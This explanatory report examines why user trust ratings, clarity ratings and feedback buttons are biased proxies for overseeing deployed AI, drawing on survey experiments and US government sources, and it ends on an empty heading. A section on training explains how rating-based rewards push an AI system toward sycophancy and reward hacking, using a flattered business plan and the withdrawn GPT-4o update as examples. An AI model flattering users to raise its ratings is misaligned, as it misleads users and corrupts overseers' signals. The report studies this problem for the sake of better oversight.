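# Pitfalls of using self-reported user trust as a signal for AI oversight

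## What trust and clarity ratings measure and how they are used in oversight

Self-reported trust is a person's own statement of how confident they are in a system, usually given as a point on a scale. Companies that run AI systems, and public bodies that offer them to citizens, collect these ratings along with ratings of whether answers were clear or helpful. They do so partly for oversight, which means checking how a system behaves after release and correcting it when it goes wrong. Asking users is cheaper and faster than having someone who knows the subject check answers one at a time, so user ratings often serve as a proxy for what overseers want to know. But users often can't judge that themselves. For example, a taxpayer who gets a clear, polite but wrong answer about a filing deadline has good reason to rate it highly if they don't yet know it is wrong.

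### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, reliance is the behavior of acting on its output, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves to be relied on for a given task. People use the word "trust" loosely for all three, but in ordinary life one can easily occur without the others.

A driver might give her navigation app 2 out of 7 for trust in a survey because it once sent her down a closed road, yet still follow its directions every morning because the alternative is reading a map at traffic lights. Her trust is low, but her reliance is nearly total. If the app picks the fastest route on nineteen days out of twenty, it is trustworthy for this task, though it may be useless at warning a truck driver about low bridges. An overseer who saw only the survey might wrongly conclude that the app was poor and that drivers were about to give it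 up.

Overseers should want users to have calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. A high trust rating doesn't show that trust is calibrated. If a system is right 60 percent of the time and its users rate their trust at 6 out of 7, a drop in their trust would be an improvement. An average rating can also hide whether trust is calibrated. Suppose a navigation app is excellent in the old town and bad in a new housing estate. One driver rates it 6 in the old town and 2 in the estate, and another rates it 4 everywhere. Both average 4, but only the first driver's ratings reflect where the app is reliable.

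### Clarity ratings and user reactions

A clarity rating is a person's own judgment of how understandable an answer or explanation was. In the US Internal Revenue Service's *2024 Individual Filers (Paper and E-filers) Survey*, for example, taxpayers rate from 1 to 10 how "clear and understandable" they found the information on electronic filing. A clarity rating concerns something the person has just read, while a trust questionnaire usually concerns the system as a whole and includes some expectation about its future answers. Clarity and trust can differ, since a reader may find a sales pitch clear without believing it. A clarity rating also doesn't test comprehension, because someone who has misunderstood a paragraph without noticing will still call it clear.

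A user reaction is a mark left on an answer, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart. The button often comes without a question, so a thumbs up may mean that the answer was correct, or fast, or funny, or that it took the user's side in a quarrel. Users also choose which answers to mark, and the lack of a mark usually has no clear meaning. In a questionnaire, by contrast, everyone responds to the same statements, and there are usually several, so a researcher can check one response against another.

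Different kinds of rating can share the same format. If a survey explicitly asks about trust and offers thumbs up and thumbs down as answers, the response is self-reported trust, even though it looks like the icon under a chatbot's reply. Most evidence from deployed AI products concerns that icon, and the findings apply to trust questionnaires only to the extent that users would have used the two in the same way.

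### Random and systematic error

A simple model helps in thinking about how any of these ratings can go wrong:

*rating = quality + bias + noise*

Quality is what the overseer wants to know, such as how much people should rely on the system, expressed on the same scale as the rating. Noise is random error, such as when someone hurries or misreads the scale, and it averages out to zero over many people. Bias is systematic error, which pushes ratings in the same direction on average. Its sources include acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and possibly a pleasant tone.

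Averaging many answers reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a system deserves a 4 on a seven-point scale, users rate it 0.8 too high on average, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The scatter of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. With 100 answers, the average will fall 95% of the time between about 4.5 and 5.1. With 10,000 answers, that range narrows to between 4.77 and 4.83, but it is still centered 0.8 too high.

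Who replies can also bias the results. In its *Automated Chatbot Interaction Survey*, the IRS planned to survey users of eight of its chatbots. It counted about 4.8 million sessions a year and proposed to send some 1.2 million invitations. It expected between 2.26 and 2.69 percent of the people invited to answer, for a total of 30,848 replies, and promised quarterly margins of error of 1 to 4.5 percentage points for each chatbot. Those margins account for random sampling error but not for the possibility that the roughly 97 percent of people who ignore the invitation had a different experience from those who answer.

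The IRS plans to correct for non-response by giving more weight to replies from underrepresented groups, based on chatbot usage, season and, where available, demographics. This can correct for retirees replying more often than students, but not for unhappy people replying more often than happy ones within every group. In a hypothetical case where 60 percent of all users were satisfied, and 2 percent of satisfied users replied against 3.4 percent of the rest, the overall response rate would be about 2.6 percent, as the IRS expects. The survey would put satisfaction at 47 percent, with a margin of error of roughly half a point. No one could detect the error from the survey's own figures.

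Bias does less harm in comparisons if it stays constant. If users overrate a system by 0.8 points in both March and April, subtracting one month's average from the other removes the bias and leaves the true change in quality. But a new version with a warmer manner might lose half a point of quality and gain half a point of bias, and the average rating would not change.

### Monitoring and training

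Organizations use ratings in two ways, which place very different demands on the ratings. One is monitoring, in which an operator watches the score over time and treats a fall as an alarm. *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2024), from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), describes this general pattern for government websites. It encourages agencies to build dashboards and automatic alerts for sudden drops in measures such as page views or completed transactions. Such an alert changes nothing by itself but prompts someone to investigate.

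Monitoring can work with a fairly poor measure because a person checks before anything is changed. A constant bias does not matter much, since it does not affect changes in the score. Noise limits how small a fall the operator can detect. With 400 replies a week and 75 percent of them favorable, chance alone will often move the weekly figure by two points or more. A false alarm wastes some staff time. It is worse if the score fails to fall because users still like answers that have become less accurate, so a steady score is weaker evidence than a falling one.

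In training, the score becomes a reward. Typically, a developer collects ratings of many answers and uses them to train a reward model, which learns to predict an answer's rating. The developer then adjusts the AI system over many rounds so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. No person inspects each adjustment. Training reinforces whatever raises the rating, and in the simple model above, only higher quality and greater bias do so consistently.

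Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a fatal flaw. One answer explains the flaw. Its quality is 5 and bias adds nothing, so it gets a 5. Another praises the plan and mentions the flaw only in a subordinate clause. Its quality is 3.5, but the praise adds 2 points, so it gets a 5.5. Training on these ratings moves the system toward praise, and each similar pair moves it further. Honest ratings from well-meaning people can therefore produce sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the developer wanted it to measure. The best-known example from a deployed product is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew because it flattered users.

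The example also shows why a measure can be good enough for monitoring but not for use as a training reward. Monitoring covers only the answers the system ordinarily gives, so if it seldom flatters users, flattery barely affects the average rating. Training searches among all the answers the system could give, including ones it has hardly ever produced, and favors those that score well, so the result depends on how bias differs among them. A developer might find that ratings agreed well with expert judgments on last month's answers, yet still train the system to give worse answers by using those ratings as a reward.

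For some qualities, such as whether the tone suited the user or whether the answer was too long, the user's opinion is very nearly what the rating is meant to measure. The bias term is therefore small almost by definition, and an outside expert would do worse. The objection to user ratings applies where users judge something they cannot check.

### Human factors in NIST AI 800-4

Official guidance treats user perception as something to monitor, but there is no agreed method yet. The fullest guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts the monitoring of released systems into six categories: functionality, operations,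 human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact, for example to make sure that outputs are high quality and that the system is transparent to its users.

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the authors suggest the subject may be relatively underexplored. One gap they list is a limited understanding of users' intentions and perceptions. Chat logs show what people did with a chatbot, and the authors cite researchers who called for more work to separate users' trust in chatbots from their sense of having a relationship with one. Operators also often do not know who their users are, and the stakes depend on this because a child and a doctor may ask the same system the same question.

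Asking users for ratings directly places a burden on them. One workshop participant expected automated requests such as pop-up surveys to go unanswered, or to draw replies only from "people who are unhappy". This is the non-response problem from the IRS example, with the added guess that it would skew ratings negative. Acquiescence has the opposite effect because it inflates agreement, but an overseer cannot count on the two biases cancelling out. Rao and colleagues were using meeting notes to record what practitioners find difficult, so the remark is informed opinion, not an estimate of the size of the effect.

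In the same part of the document, one participant asked how teams bring the latest customer feedback into fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and another asked how to monitor manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy. Fine-tuning on customer feedback makes that monitoring harder. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A developer who has trained a system to earn thumbs up can no longer treat a rise in thumbs up as independent evidence that the system has improved.

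### The federal trust question

The US government asks the public directly about trust. Section 280 of OMB's Circular A-11, the guidance that federal agencies follow in preparing their budgets, covers customer experience. It requires "high-impact service providers", federal bodies with a very large number of customers or a large effect on the people they serve, to survey people after a transaction and send the results to OMB every quarter.

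The wording of the trust statement has varied. The 2024 edition required "I trust [Agency X] to deliver on its [mission Y]". An explainer on performance.gov, *What is the Trust in Major Government Service Providers dashboard?*, offers agencies a choice between "This interaction increased my trust in" the provider and a statement of trust in the provider to meet the country's commitment to some group. A guide on digital.gov, *Requirements for transforming federal customer experience and service delivery*, gives only the "increased my trust" version. OMB's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025) doesn't include the current wording, because OMB now leaves the text of the questions to separate survey guidelines. The 2025 edition was the latest on performance.gov's *Resources* page as of July 2026.

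The alternative wordings measure different things: "I trust the agency" measures a level of trust, while "this interaction increased my trust" measures a change. A veteran who has always had full confidence in an agency can truthfully disagree that today's visit increased it, while someone who still dislikes the agency, but less than yesterday, can truthfully agree. Agreement is also the favorable answer in every version, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would raise scores on all of them. Because users are rating their trust in the agency, a chatbot user annoyed by the size of a tax bill may give a low rating even after a faultless answer.

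The scoring method also makes the trust measure less precise. Agencies may offer thumbs up and thumbs down or a five-point scale, and the target is for 75 percent of respondents to express trust. On the five-point scale, a 4 or a 5 counts as trust. Under the 2024 rules, however, only people who gave a 5 were asked what had made the difference. Those who gave a 4 were asked "What could have been better?", so the same answer could count as trust in the headline figure and still prompt a request for complaints. A rating in the middle of the scale counts against the agency, but people offered only thumbs have to choose up or down, so an agency's score could well change just because it switched formats. OMB shows some awareness of such limits. An approval form for these surveys, the *Request for Approval under the "Generic Clearance for Improving Customer Experience"* (2025), requires agencies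 that publish summaries to warn readers against generalizing beyond the sample. This requirement does not cover the quarterly data that agencies report to OMB.

The 2025 text contains no item on clarity. The closest item in the performance.gov explainer is a checkbox that reads "I understand what was being asked of me throughout the process", which agencies must include only where it applies. Respondents tick it as a reason for their trust, so a blank box may mean that they did not understand, or that they understood but something else mattered more. The box also covers only what the agency asked of them, so respondents could tick it even if they did not understand an answer to their own question.

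The 2025 text does not mention chatbots or AI either. It encourages surveys across the several channels of a service, and agencies must survey users of whichever services they designate, which can include chatbots. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, reports that the chatbot and live chat of the agency's collections arm are both designated services. At the end of a session, the chatbot asks whether the information was helpful and says that the IRS is collecting the replies to improve its service. IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collect nor review the replies.

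The auditors tested the chatbot in March 2025. Of the 53 search terms they entered, 44 were not recognized or got an insufficient response, and in some cases the chatbot returned programming code. They also found 29 responses that needed improvement across 206 conversation paths, some with broken links. The ratings might have revealed many of these problems if anyone had read them, since a user who types "Debit Card" and gets the opening menu again, as the auditors did, can tell that something has gone wrong. But the survey appeared only in sessions that had not passed to a human, which left out many of the people the chatbot had failed. This chatbot also gives preprogrammed replies and uses no generative AI, so users could see most of its failures. Users would find it much harder to notice a wrong answer from a system that writes fluently.

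## Survey experiments on agreement and socially acceptable answers

Users who can judge an answer well may still give a misleading rating, because ratings also depend on how the question is worded, who asks it and which reply seems acceptable. Survey researchers study these influences by randomly splitting a sample into groups and giving each group a different version of the same question. Because the split is random, the groups should hold the same opinions on average, so any gap between their replies beyond sampling error must come from the question.

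Most of these experiments concern politics, medicine or work, and they measured opinions with questionnaires. The results therefore apply more readily to questionnaires about trust and clarity than to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers.

### Why people agree with statements

Some survey respondents agree with just about any assertion, a tendency called acquiescence. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites more than a hundred studies showing this. Acquiescence is one of the best documented reasons to doubt that all question wordings are equally good. Survey designers long assumed they were, since each wording gave its own insight into what respondents thought, but in a 1999 review of survey methods, the psychologist Jon Krosnick described how that view was being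 challenged.

Several explanations for this tendency to agree have some support. Some people may be agreeable and dislike contradicting anyone. Others may take a statement in a questionnaire to be the researcher's opinion and defer to someone they think knows more. Low effort could also produce agreement. People tend to look for evidence that a claim is true before they look for evidence against it, so a respondent who stops early will usually agree. A user who reads "this assistant gives reliable answers" may remember one good answer, tick "agree" and move on. People who don't know what to think may also agree by default.

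If users agree mainly because they put in little effort, a shorter survey will help. If they agree mainly because they are uncertain, agreement will be most inflated on the questions they are least able to answer, such as whether a chatbot's medical advice is correct.

### Opposite wordings of the same claim

Without acquiescence, the share of people who call a claim true should match the share who call its negation false. Hill and Roberts (2023) tested this with political facts and rumors. For example, some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the claim that he did not. On 52 of 53 questions, more people accepted the original claim than rejected its negation. In one extreme case, 64 percent accepted the claim that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server, but only 22 percent rejected the claim that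 he had not.

*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a later reanalysis and replication, upholds that main result but reaches a different conclusion about who acquiesces. Hill and Roberts had originally found more acquiescence among less educated people, consistent with decades of research. But that finding came from 14 of the 2,055 respondents in one survey, who had answered "none of the above" about their education, which the survey platform stored as −3105. Without them, respondents with postgraduate degrees acquiesced most.

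To find out why, the replication team reran the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from the original platform, Lucid, and 3,036 from Bovitz–Forthright, a panel with a record of better responses. The gap between the two wordings averaged about 12 percentage points on Lucid, close to the original 15. It was 5 points on Bovitz–Forthright, where education made no difference. One question concerned a rumor that people in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. The wording changed belief in the rumor by nearly 25 points among Lucid respondents who reported a postgraduate degree, but made no significant difference on Bovitz–Forthright.

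The team concluded that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had created the link with education. Screening out people who failed attention checks weakened the link but did not fully remove it. Political knowledge was unrelated to acquiescence, so deference by well-informed people is an unlikely explanation. Low effort looks like the main cause, at least in paid online panels. People who answer a chatbot's survey are usually unpaid, so they have little reason to claim a degree they don't have, but many will want to finish as fast as possible. An operator can't assume that either the 5 or the 12 applies to its own users.

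### How acquiescence distorts percentages

A small model shows what acquiescence does to a trust score. Suppose that a share *q* of respondents agrees with any statement, and that a share *p* of the rest truly agrees with this one. Then:

*observed agreement = q + (1 − q)p*

If *q* is 0.2 and half of the other respondents trust the system, 60 percent of all respondents will say they trust it. If true trust among the others rises to 60 percent, the survey result will be 68 percent. Both results are too high, and a 10-point improvement appears as 8 points. The results are inflated less when trust is already high, because the tendency to agree doesn't change the answers of people who would have agreed anyway.

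Differences between groups are even less reliable. Suppose half of the attentive respondents in each of two groups trust a chatbot. If 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second agree with every statement, the survey will show 55 percent trust in the first and 65 percent in the second. An operator might conclude that the chatbot serves the second group better, though the groups differ only in how they answer surveys. A similar false difference can appear over time if a survey moves from a web page to a phone app and people answer more hastily.

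In this model, the replication's figures correspond to a *q* of about 0.05 on the better panel and 0.12 on Lucid. A score of 75 percent, the federal target for trust, would then correspond to true trust of about 74 percent on the better panel or 72 percent on Lucid. This error is modest for a headline figure but serious when an operator compares groups or months that differ by only two or three points.

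### Reverse-worded items

The traditional remedy is to add a reverse-worded item, a statement for which agreement signals low trust, such as "I do not trust this assistant's answers". People who agree with everything now count as distrustful on this item, so the measured share of trusting people is only *(1 − q)p*. Averaging the two items gives:

*average = (1 − q)p + q/2*

Averaging removes the upward bias. With *q* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.5, the average is the correct 50 percent. But when *p* rises to 0.6, the average rises only to 58 percent, so a 10-point improvement still looks like 8. Averaging also puts everyone who acquiesces at the midpoint, and Saris and colleagues object that there is no reason to think they belong there.

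Averaging the two items can reverse a false difference between groups. Suppose true trust is 80 percent in both groups and *q* is again 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. The positively worded item alone gives 82 and 86 percent. The average of both items gives 77 and 71 percent, so the group that seemed more trusting now seems less trusting.

An operator can do better by analyzing the two items separately, because the gap between them equals *q* in this model. If 60 percent of people agree that they trust an assistant, and only 40 percent of a similar group reject the statement that they do not, then *q* is 0.2. Dividing 0.4 by the remaining 0.8 gives true trust of 50 percent among the rest. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* recommends assigning the opposite wordings at random when researchers have to use statements, which provides both figures. The correction assumes that people are equally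 prone to agree with both versions and that rejecting one means the same as accepting the other. The second assumption can fail, since someone who has used an assistant twice may reasonably reject both "I trust it" and "I distrust it".

The main objection to reverse wording is that it confuses people. To report high trust, a respondent has to disagree with a negative statement, and someone reading quickly may miss the word "not". If most users trust the system, careless readers will agree with both versions and give the same answers as people who agree with everything. The calculated *q* then mixes acquiescence with misreading. Saris and colleagues found evidence of this difficulty when they asked people across Europe about doctors. Statements that doctors "rarely" do something produced much poorer data than statements that they "usually" do it. They add that harder questions may tire respondents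 and make their later answers worse.

### Item-specific questions

Another remedy is to replace the statement with an item-specific question, so that respondents rate the dimension the researcher cares about instead of agreeing or disagreeing. For example, "I trust this assistant's tax answers: agree or disagree?" becomes "How much do you trust this assistant's tax answers: not at all, a little, somewhat, a lot or completely?"

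The change also removes an ambiguity. Someone who disagrees that an assistant is "usually accurate" probably thinks it is often wrong, but might think it is always right. "Strongly agree" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the assistant is extremely accurate or that the respondent is extremely sure. People who stick to different readings will give answers that differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

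Saris and colleagues made the largest comparison of the formats, running four experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples in many countries. Respondents answered three questions on a topic in the main questionnaire. About an hour later, when most would have forgotten their exact answers, randomly chosen groups answered the same questions again, often in another format. The researchers used the correlations between these answers to estimate each question's reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity, in their model, is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions rather than their habits in using that answer format. Multiplying the two gives the question's quality, which is the share of all variation in the answers that reflects real differences of opinion.

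| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree or true/not true |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

These are averages across countries, with exceptions. In Belgium the statements about people's jobs did better than the item-specific questions. Adding answer options to agree/disagree questions did not help, and on the effects of immigration the five-point scale did better than the seven- and eleven-point versions. In three of the four experiments, most of the difference was in validity, so people's habits with the agree/disagree format were distorting their answers. The experiments can't separate two possible habits, acquiescence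 and differing interpretations of "strongly".

The table leaves out a question on whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its quality was only 0.21 in the item-specific format, and 0.20 or 0.48 with agree/disagree statements, depending on the wording. The researchers suspect that people did not know the answer. This question is the closest to asking users whether a chatbot gives them correct information, and better answer options did not fix its low quality.

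Other experiments found less benefit from item-specific questions. Lelkes and Weiss, in *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), compared the two formats using questions on political influence in the American National Election Study. Neither format was more reliable or more valid, even among respondents prone to acquiescence. Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (2019), tested both formats on a trust scale. They randomly gave 64 people in Wisconsin either agree/disagree statements, such as that medical researchers work very hard to keep participants safe, or item-specific questions, such as how hard researchers work to keep participants safe. The agree/disagree scale was more reliable, but neither was more valid. People answered the item-specific questions more carefully, but on some of them were also more likely to choose one of the last options they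 heard.

Higher reliability is not clearly an advantage here. Researchers often measure it by how well a person's answers to different items match, and if someone agrees with everything, their answers match perfectly when all the items are worded in the same direction. With only 32 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in validity.

Ratings of websites are closer to ratings of an AI product. Two hundred IBM employees rated car-insurance websites they had recently used, half with agree/disagree statements and half with item-specific scales. Twelve of 14 comparisons showed no significant difference. In the other two, the agree/disagree ratings were lower, the opposite of what acquiescence would produce. With 100 people per version, the study could easily have missed a bias of a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. It also compared only average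 ratings, and two formats with the same average can differ in how well they distinguish satisfied from dissatisfied people. Still, it suggests that acquiescence is small when people have recently used a product and are rating qualities they can judge, such as whether a site is easy to navigate.

*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* describes the evidence that agree/disagree statements inflate agreement as more settled than the evidence on how acquiescence affects criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts the outcome it is meant to stand for. For an operator starting a new survey, item-specific questions are probably the better choice, since they remove a known source of inflation with little effort. An operator with years of agree/disagree data has a harder choice, because scores from a new format would not be directly comparable with the old ones. Giving each format to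 a random half of users for a few months would show how much the scores differ.

Acquiescence can affect feedback buttons in a product that ask "Was this answer helpful?", because "yes" is the agreeable reply. A bare thumb icon makes no claim that a user could agree with, so acquiescence is probably a smaller problem there than differences between users who click and users who don't.

### Socially acceptable answers

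Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that others will view favorably. Unlike acquiescence, it depends on what the answer reveals about the respondent, so it can raise or lower ratings. Switching to item-specific questions does not remove it, because answering "completely" can be as embarrassing as answering "strongly agree".

Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, reviewed research on topics such as illegal drug use, abortion and sexual behavior. They concluded that misreporting was common and depended largely on the situation. People edited their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with someone who might find out, so only those with something embarrassing to report had a reason to misreport.

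Using AI may be a sensitive topic at some universities. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use of AI and then about their peers' use, which lets people describe common behavior without admitting to it. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at 90 percent. Imas described a similar gap in frequency on the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. The median estimate for other students was four to five days a week, while the largest group said they used AI no more than one day a week themselves.

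The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates in a separate survey to explain the gap. Many cited shame and fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. Ling, Kale and Imas conclude that social desirability bias is a key cause of the gap.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 30-point gap is weak evidence for the size of the bias. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, because they see it open on laptops all over campus. Students often overestimate their peers' drinking too. The follow-up survey can't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap, since it collected students' theories about other students.

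The comparison itself may also be flawed. As The Hechinger Report describes it, 90 percent of students believed that "the average student on campus uses AI". If 60 percent of students use AI, then a typical student does, and every student could truthfully say so. The gap between 60 and 90 percent could therefore arise without anyone hiding their own AI use. The difference in reported frequency is harder to explain this way.

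*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports a survey at a liberal arts college in which students instead estimated what percentage of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Their average estimate was 64.5 percent, and 62.0 percent reported using AI at least occasionally themselves. The second question could include use outside schoolwork, but the near match still suggests that the Chicago gap depends on the campus, the wording or both.

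Vietnamese data give better evidence of concealment. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment, which doesn't rely on guesses about peers. A random half of the respondents see a list of harmless activities and report how many they have done, without revealing which. The other half see the same list plus the sensitive activity. If the first group averages 2.0 activities and the second averages 2.3, about 30 percent of people have done the sensitive one. Nguyen and Goto found almost three times as much AI-assisted cheating this way as with direct questions. But admitting to cheating is more serious than admitting to ordinary use, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would hide that they asked a chatbot for a summary.

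All these studies measured reports of behavior, not trust, so applying their results to trust ratings requires a further inference, though a small one. A student who would be ashamed to admit using a chatbot may also be reluctant to say that she trusts it. If a company's managers have said that everyone should adopt an AI assistant, employees may be reluctant to report low trust, especially if they suspect their replies can be traced. The interviewer on the Chicago Booth podcast suggested that employees might overstate their AI use where employers want it, and Imas agreed that the setting matters. This was a remark, not a research finding, but it is consistent with Tourangeau and Yan's conclusion that misreporting depends on the situation.

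An overseer can't correct for social desirability bias by subtracting a fixed amount. If a university and a bank use the same assistant and get trust ratings of 3.9 and 5.2 out of 7, some of the difference may reflect what people at each place feel free to admit. A policy change could also shift the ratings at either place even if the assistant stayed the same.

Promising anonymity doesn't solve the problem, since the Chicago survey was anonymous. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that indirect methods sometimes confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive. Someone who had no qualms about rating a chatbot may wonder why the survey takes such trouble to protect her answer. List experiments also give an estimate only for a whole group, so they can't show which users trust the system or on which tasks.

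### Who asks the question

People may also want to please the person asking. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, measured this in 450 interviews in Bangalore, India. Participants compared two versions of a technology and believed that the interviewer had developed one of them. When the two were identical, participants were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the interviewer's, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator. They favored the interviewer's version even when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

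A ratio of two and a half means that about 71 people in 100 chose the interviewer's version, instead of the expected 50. This effect is much larger than the few points of acquiescence on the better survey panel. But the participants sat face to face with someone whose work they were judging, and the gap in status probably added to the pressure. A company's online form may also come from the team that made the product, but the user sees no one who might be disappointed. The result applies most directly to interviews and supervised pilot tests, which developers and public bodies often run before a release. It may also apply to services for poor or dependent users, who may feel that they can't risk offending the provider.

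A chatbot can ask users to rate the chatbot itself. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people work with a computer and then rate its performance. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. People who answered on the computer they were rating gave higher and less varied ratings. A second experiment with 30 people and talking computers had the same result. No one believed that the computers had feelings, so the researchers interpreted this as a social habit that people apply without thinking. Both samples were small, with about ten people in each condition.

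The effect may not have lasted. *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) directly replicated an early experiment from the same line of research and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as a social partner. Heyselaar suggests that such behavior may arise only with technology that is still new. Chatbots might revive the habit, since they are newer than desktop computers and they thank users and apologize to them. But many people now use chatbots daily, and by Heyselaar's reasoning the habit would fade again. The desktop results, old and new, are a poor guide to the size of the effect when a chatbot ends a friendly conversation by asking how it did.

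An operator can measure how much its own users' trust ratings depend on who asks for them. It could randomly assign users to get the rating question from the chatbot, on a plain page after the conversation, or from an outside organization, so that the answers being rated would be equally good on average across the groups. If trust averaged 5.8 when the chatbot asked and 5.3 when the outside organization did, with similar response rates, the half-point difference would come from who was asking.

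## Experiments on how being asked changes attitudes and behavior

Reactivity is a change in attitudes or behavior caused by being measured, such as by being asked a question. Unlike social desirability bias, it doesn't require anyone to misreport. Suppose a bank's AI assistant asks a customer how much she trusts it, and the question prompts her to double-check its next answer. Her rating may be honest, but she no longer behaves like customers who weren't asked.

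Most experiments on how being asked changes attitudes and behavior concern shopping, health or charity, and researchers call this the question-behavior effect. Steven Sherman published the original demonstration in 1980. Some people predicted whether they would do something socially desirable, and others made no prediction. Afterward, 31 percent of those who had made a prediction reported doing it, against 4 percent of those who had not. Later studies have found much smaller effects.

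### How a question can change someone

Asking users whether they trust a system may create an opinion they didn't have before. Someone who has used a translation app for months may never have considered whether she trusts it. When she is surveyed, she bases her answer on whatever comes to mind, perhaps a menu the app translated well yesterday, and may later treat that answer as her settled view.

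A question can also bring an existing opinion to mind, which gives that opinion more influence on the next decision. In experiments by Morwitz and Fitzsimons, people who had answered questions about what they intended to buy became more likely to choose brands they already liked and less likely to choose brands they disliked. A trust question that worked this way would increase reliance among users who already trusted the system and reduce it among those who distrusted it, so average reliance might not change.

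The answer may instead work as a commitment. A user who has just rated her trust in an assistant 6 out of 7 may feel inconsistent if she then checks everything it tells her. This would be an example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs or standards.

The evidence doesn't settle which of these explanations matters most. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, point out that questions about giving blood affected donations 6 and 12 months later, when any opinion they had brought to mind should have faded. They also describe an experiment in which 97.8 percent of people who received a questionnaire about bowel screening returned their test kit, compared with 94.3 percent of those who were also offered £5 for completing it and 94.5 percent of those who received a questionnaire on an unrelated topic.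 Dissonance theory predicts the lower return rate with payment, because the money gives people another reason for having filled in the form. But Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found little support for any of the leading explanations.

### The financial services experiment

The best-known field experiment measured satisfaction, which is closer to trust than a prediction about one's own behavior is. *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects* (Dholakia and Morwitz, 2002) reports an experiment in which a financial services firm randomly assigned customer households to a telephone satisfaction survey or to no survey. The researchers then tracked both groups' account activity.

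A year after a phone survey, surveyed customers were more than three times as likely as unsurveyed ones to have opened new accounts and less than half as likely to have left, according to a Harvard Business Review article by Dholakia and Morwitz quoted in Genroe's *How customer surveys can affect customer purchase behaviors*. The effects grew for months and were still present at the end of the year. Taking the survey led satisfied customers to buy more and dissatisfied ones to buy less, which would be expected if the survey made existing opinions more influential.

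These effects are probably overestimated, because the experiment compared customers who had answered the survey with customers who had never been invited, leaving out those who were invited but declined. Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2007), in *Measuring the Mere Measurement Effect in Non-Experimental Field Settings*, explain why this weakens the random assignment. Suppose half of a firm's customers are enthusiasts, and 40 percent of them will buy something this year, compared with 10 percent of the rest. If 80 percent of the enthusiasts answer a survey and only 20 percent of the others do, then 34 percent of respondents will buy, compared with 25 percent of the control group. The survey would appear to have raised purchases by nine percentage points even though it had no effect.

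Dholakia and Morwitz checked whether the two groups were similar, found that respondents had held more accounts beforehand, and adjusted for that. They could not adjust for enthusiasm that didn't show up in the firm's records. Wilding and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison can matter. In seven studies that reported both analyses, the average effect was 0.42 standard deviations when the analysis included only people who had completed the questions, and 0.08 when it included everyone assigned to receive them.

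Even the direction of the effect is uncertain outside experiments. Anderson and colleagues analyzed 29 surveys that a catalog company had sent to its customers over four years. In the raw comparison, answering a survey was associated with a 15 percent rise in how often people bought. After correction for whom the company chose to survey and who chose to answer, the rise became a 17 percent fall, largest among newer customers. The correction depends on modeling assumptions, so the 17 percent figure is uncertain too. But in a later study of automotive services, summarized in the magazine strategy+business, customers who filled in a survey also took longer to come back, even though they felt better about their visit.

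### The average effect

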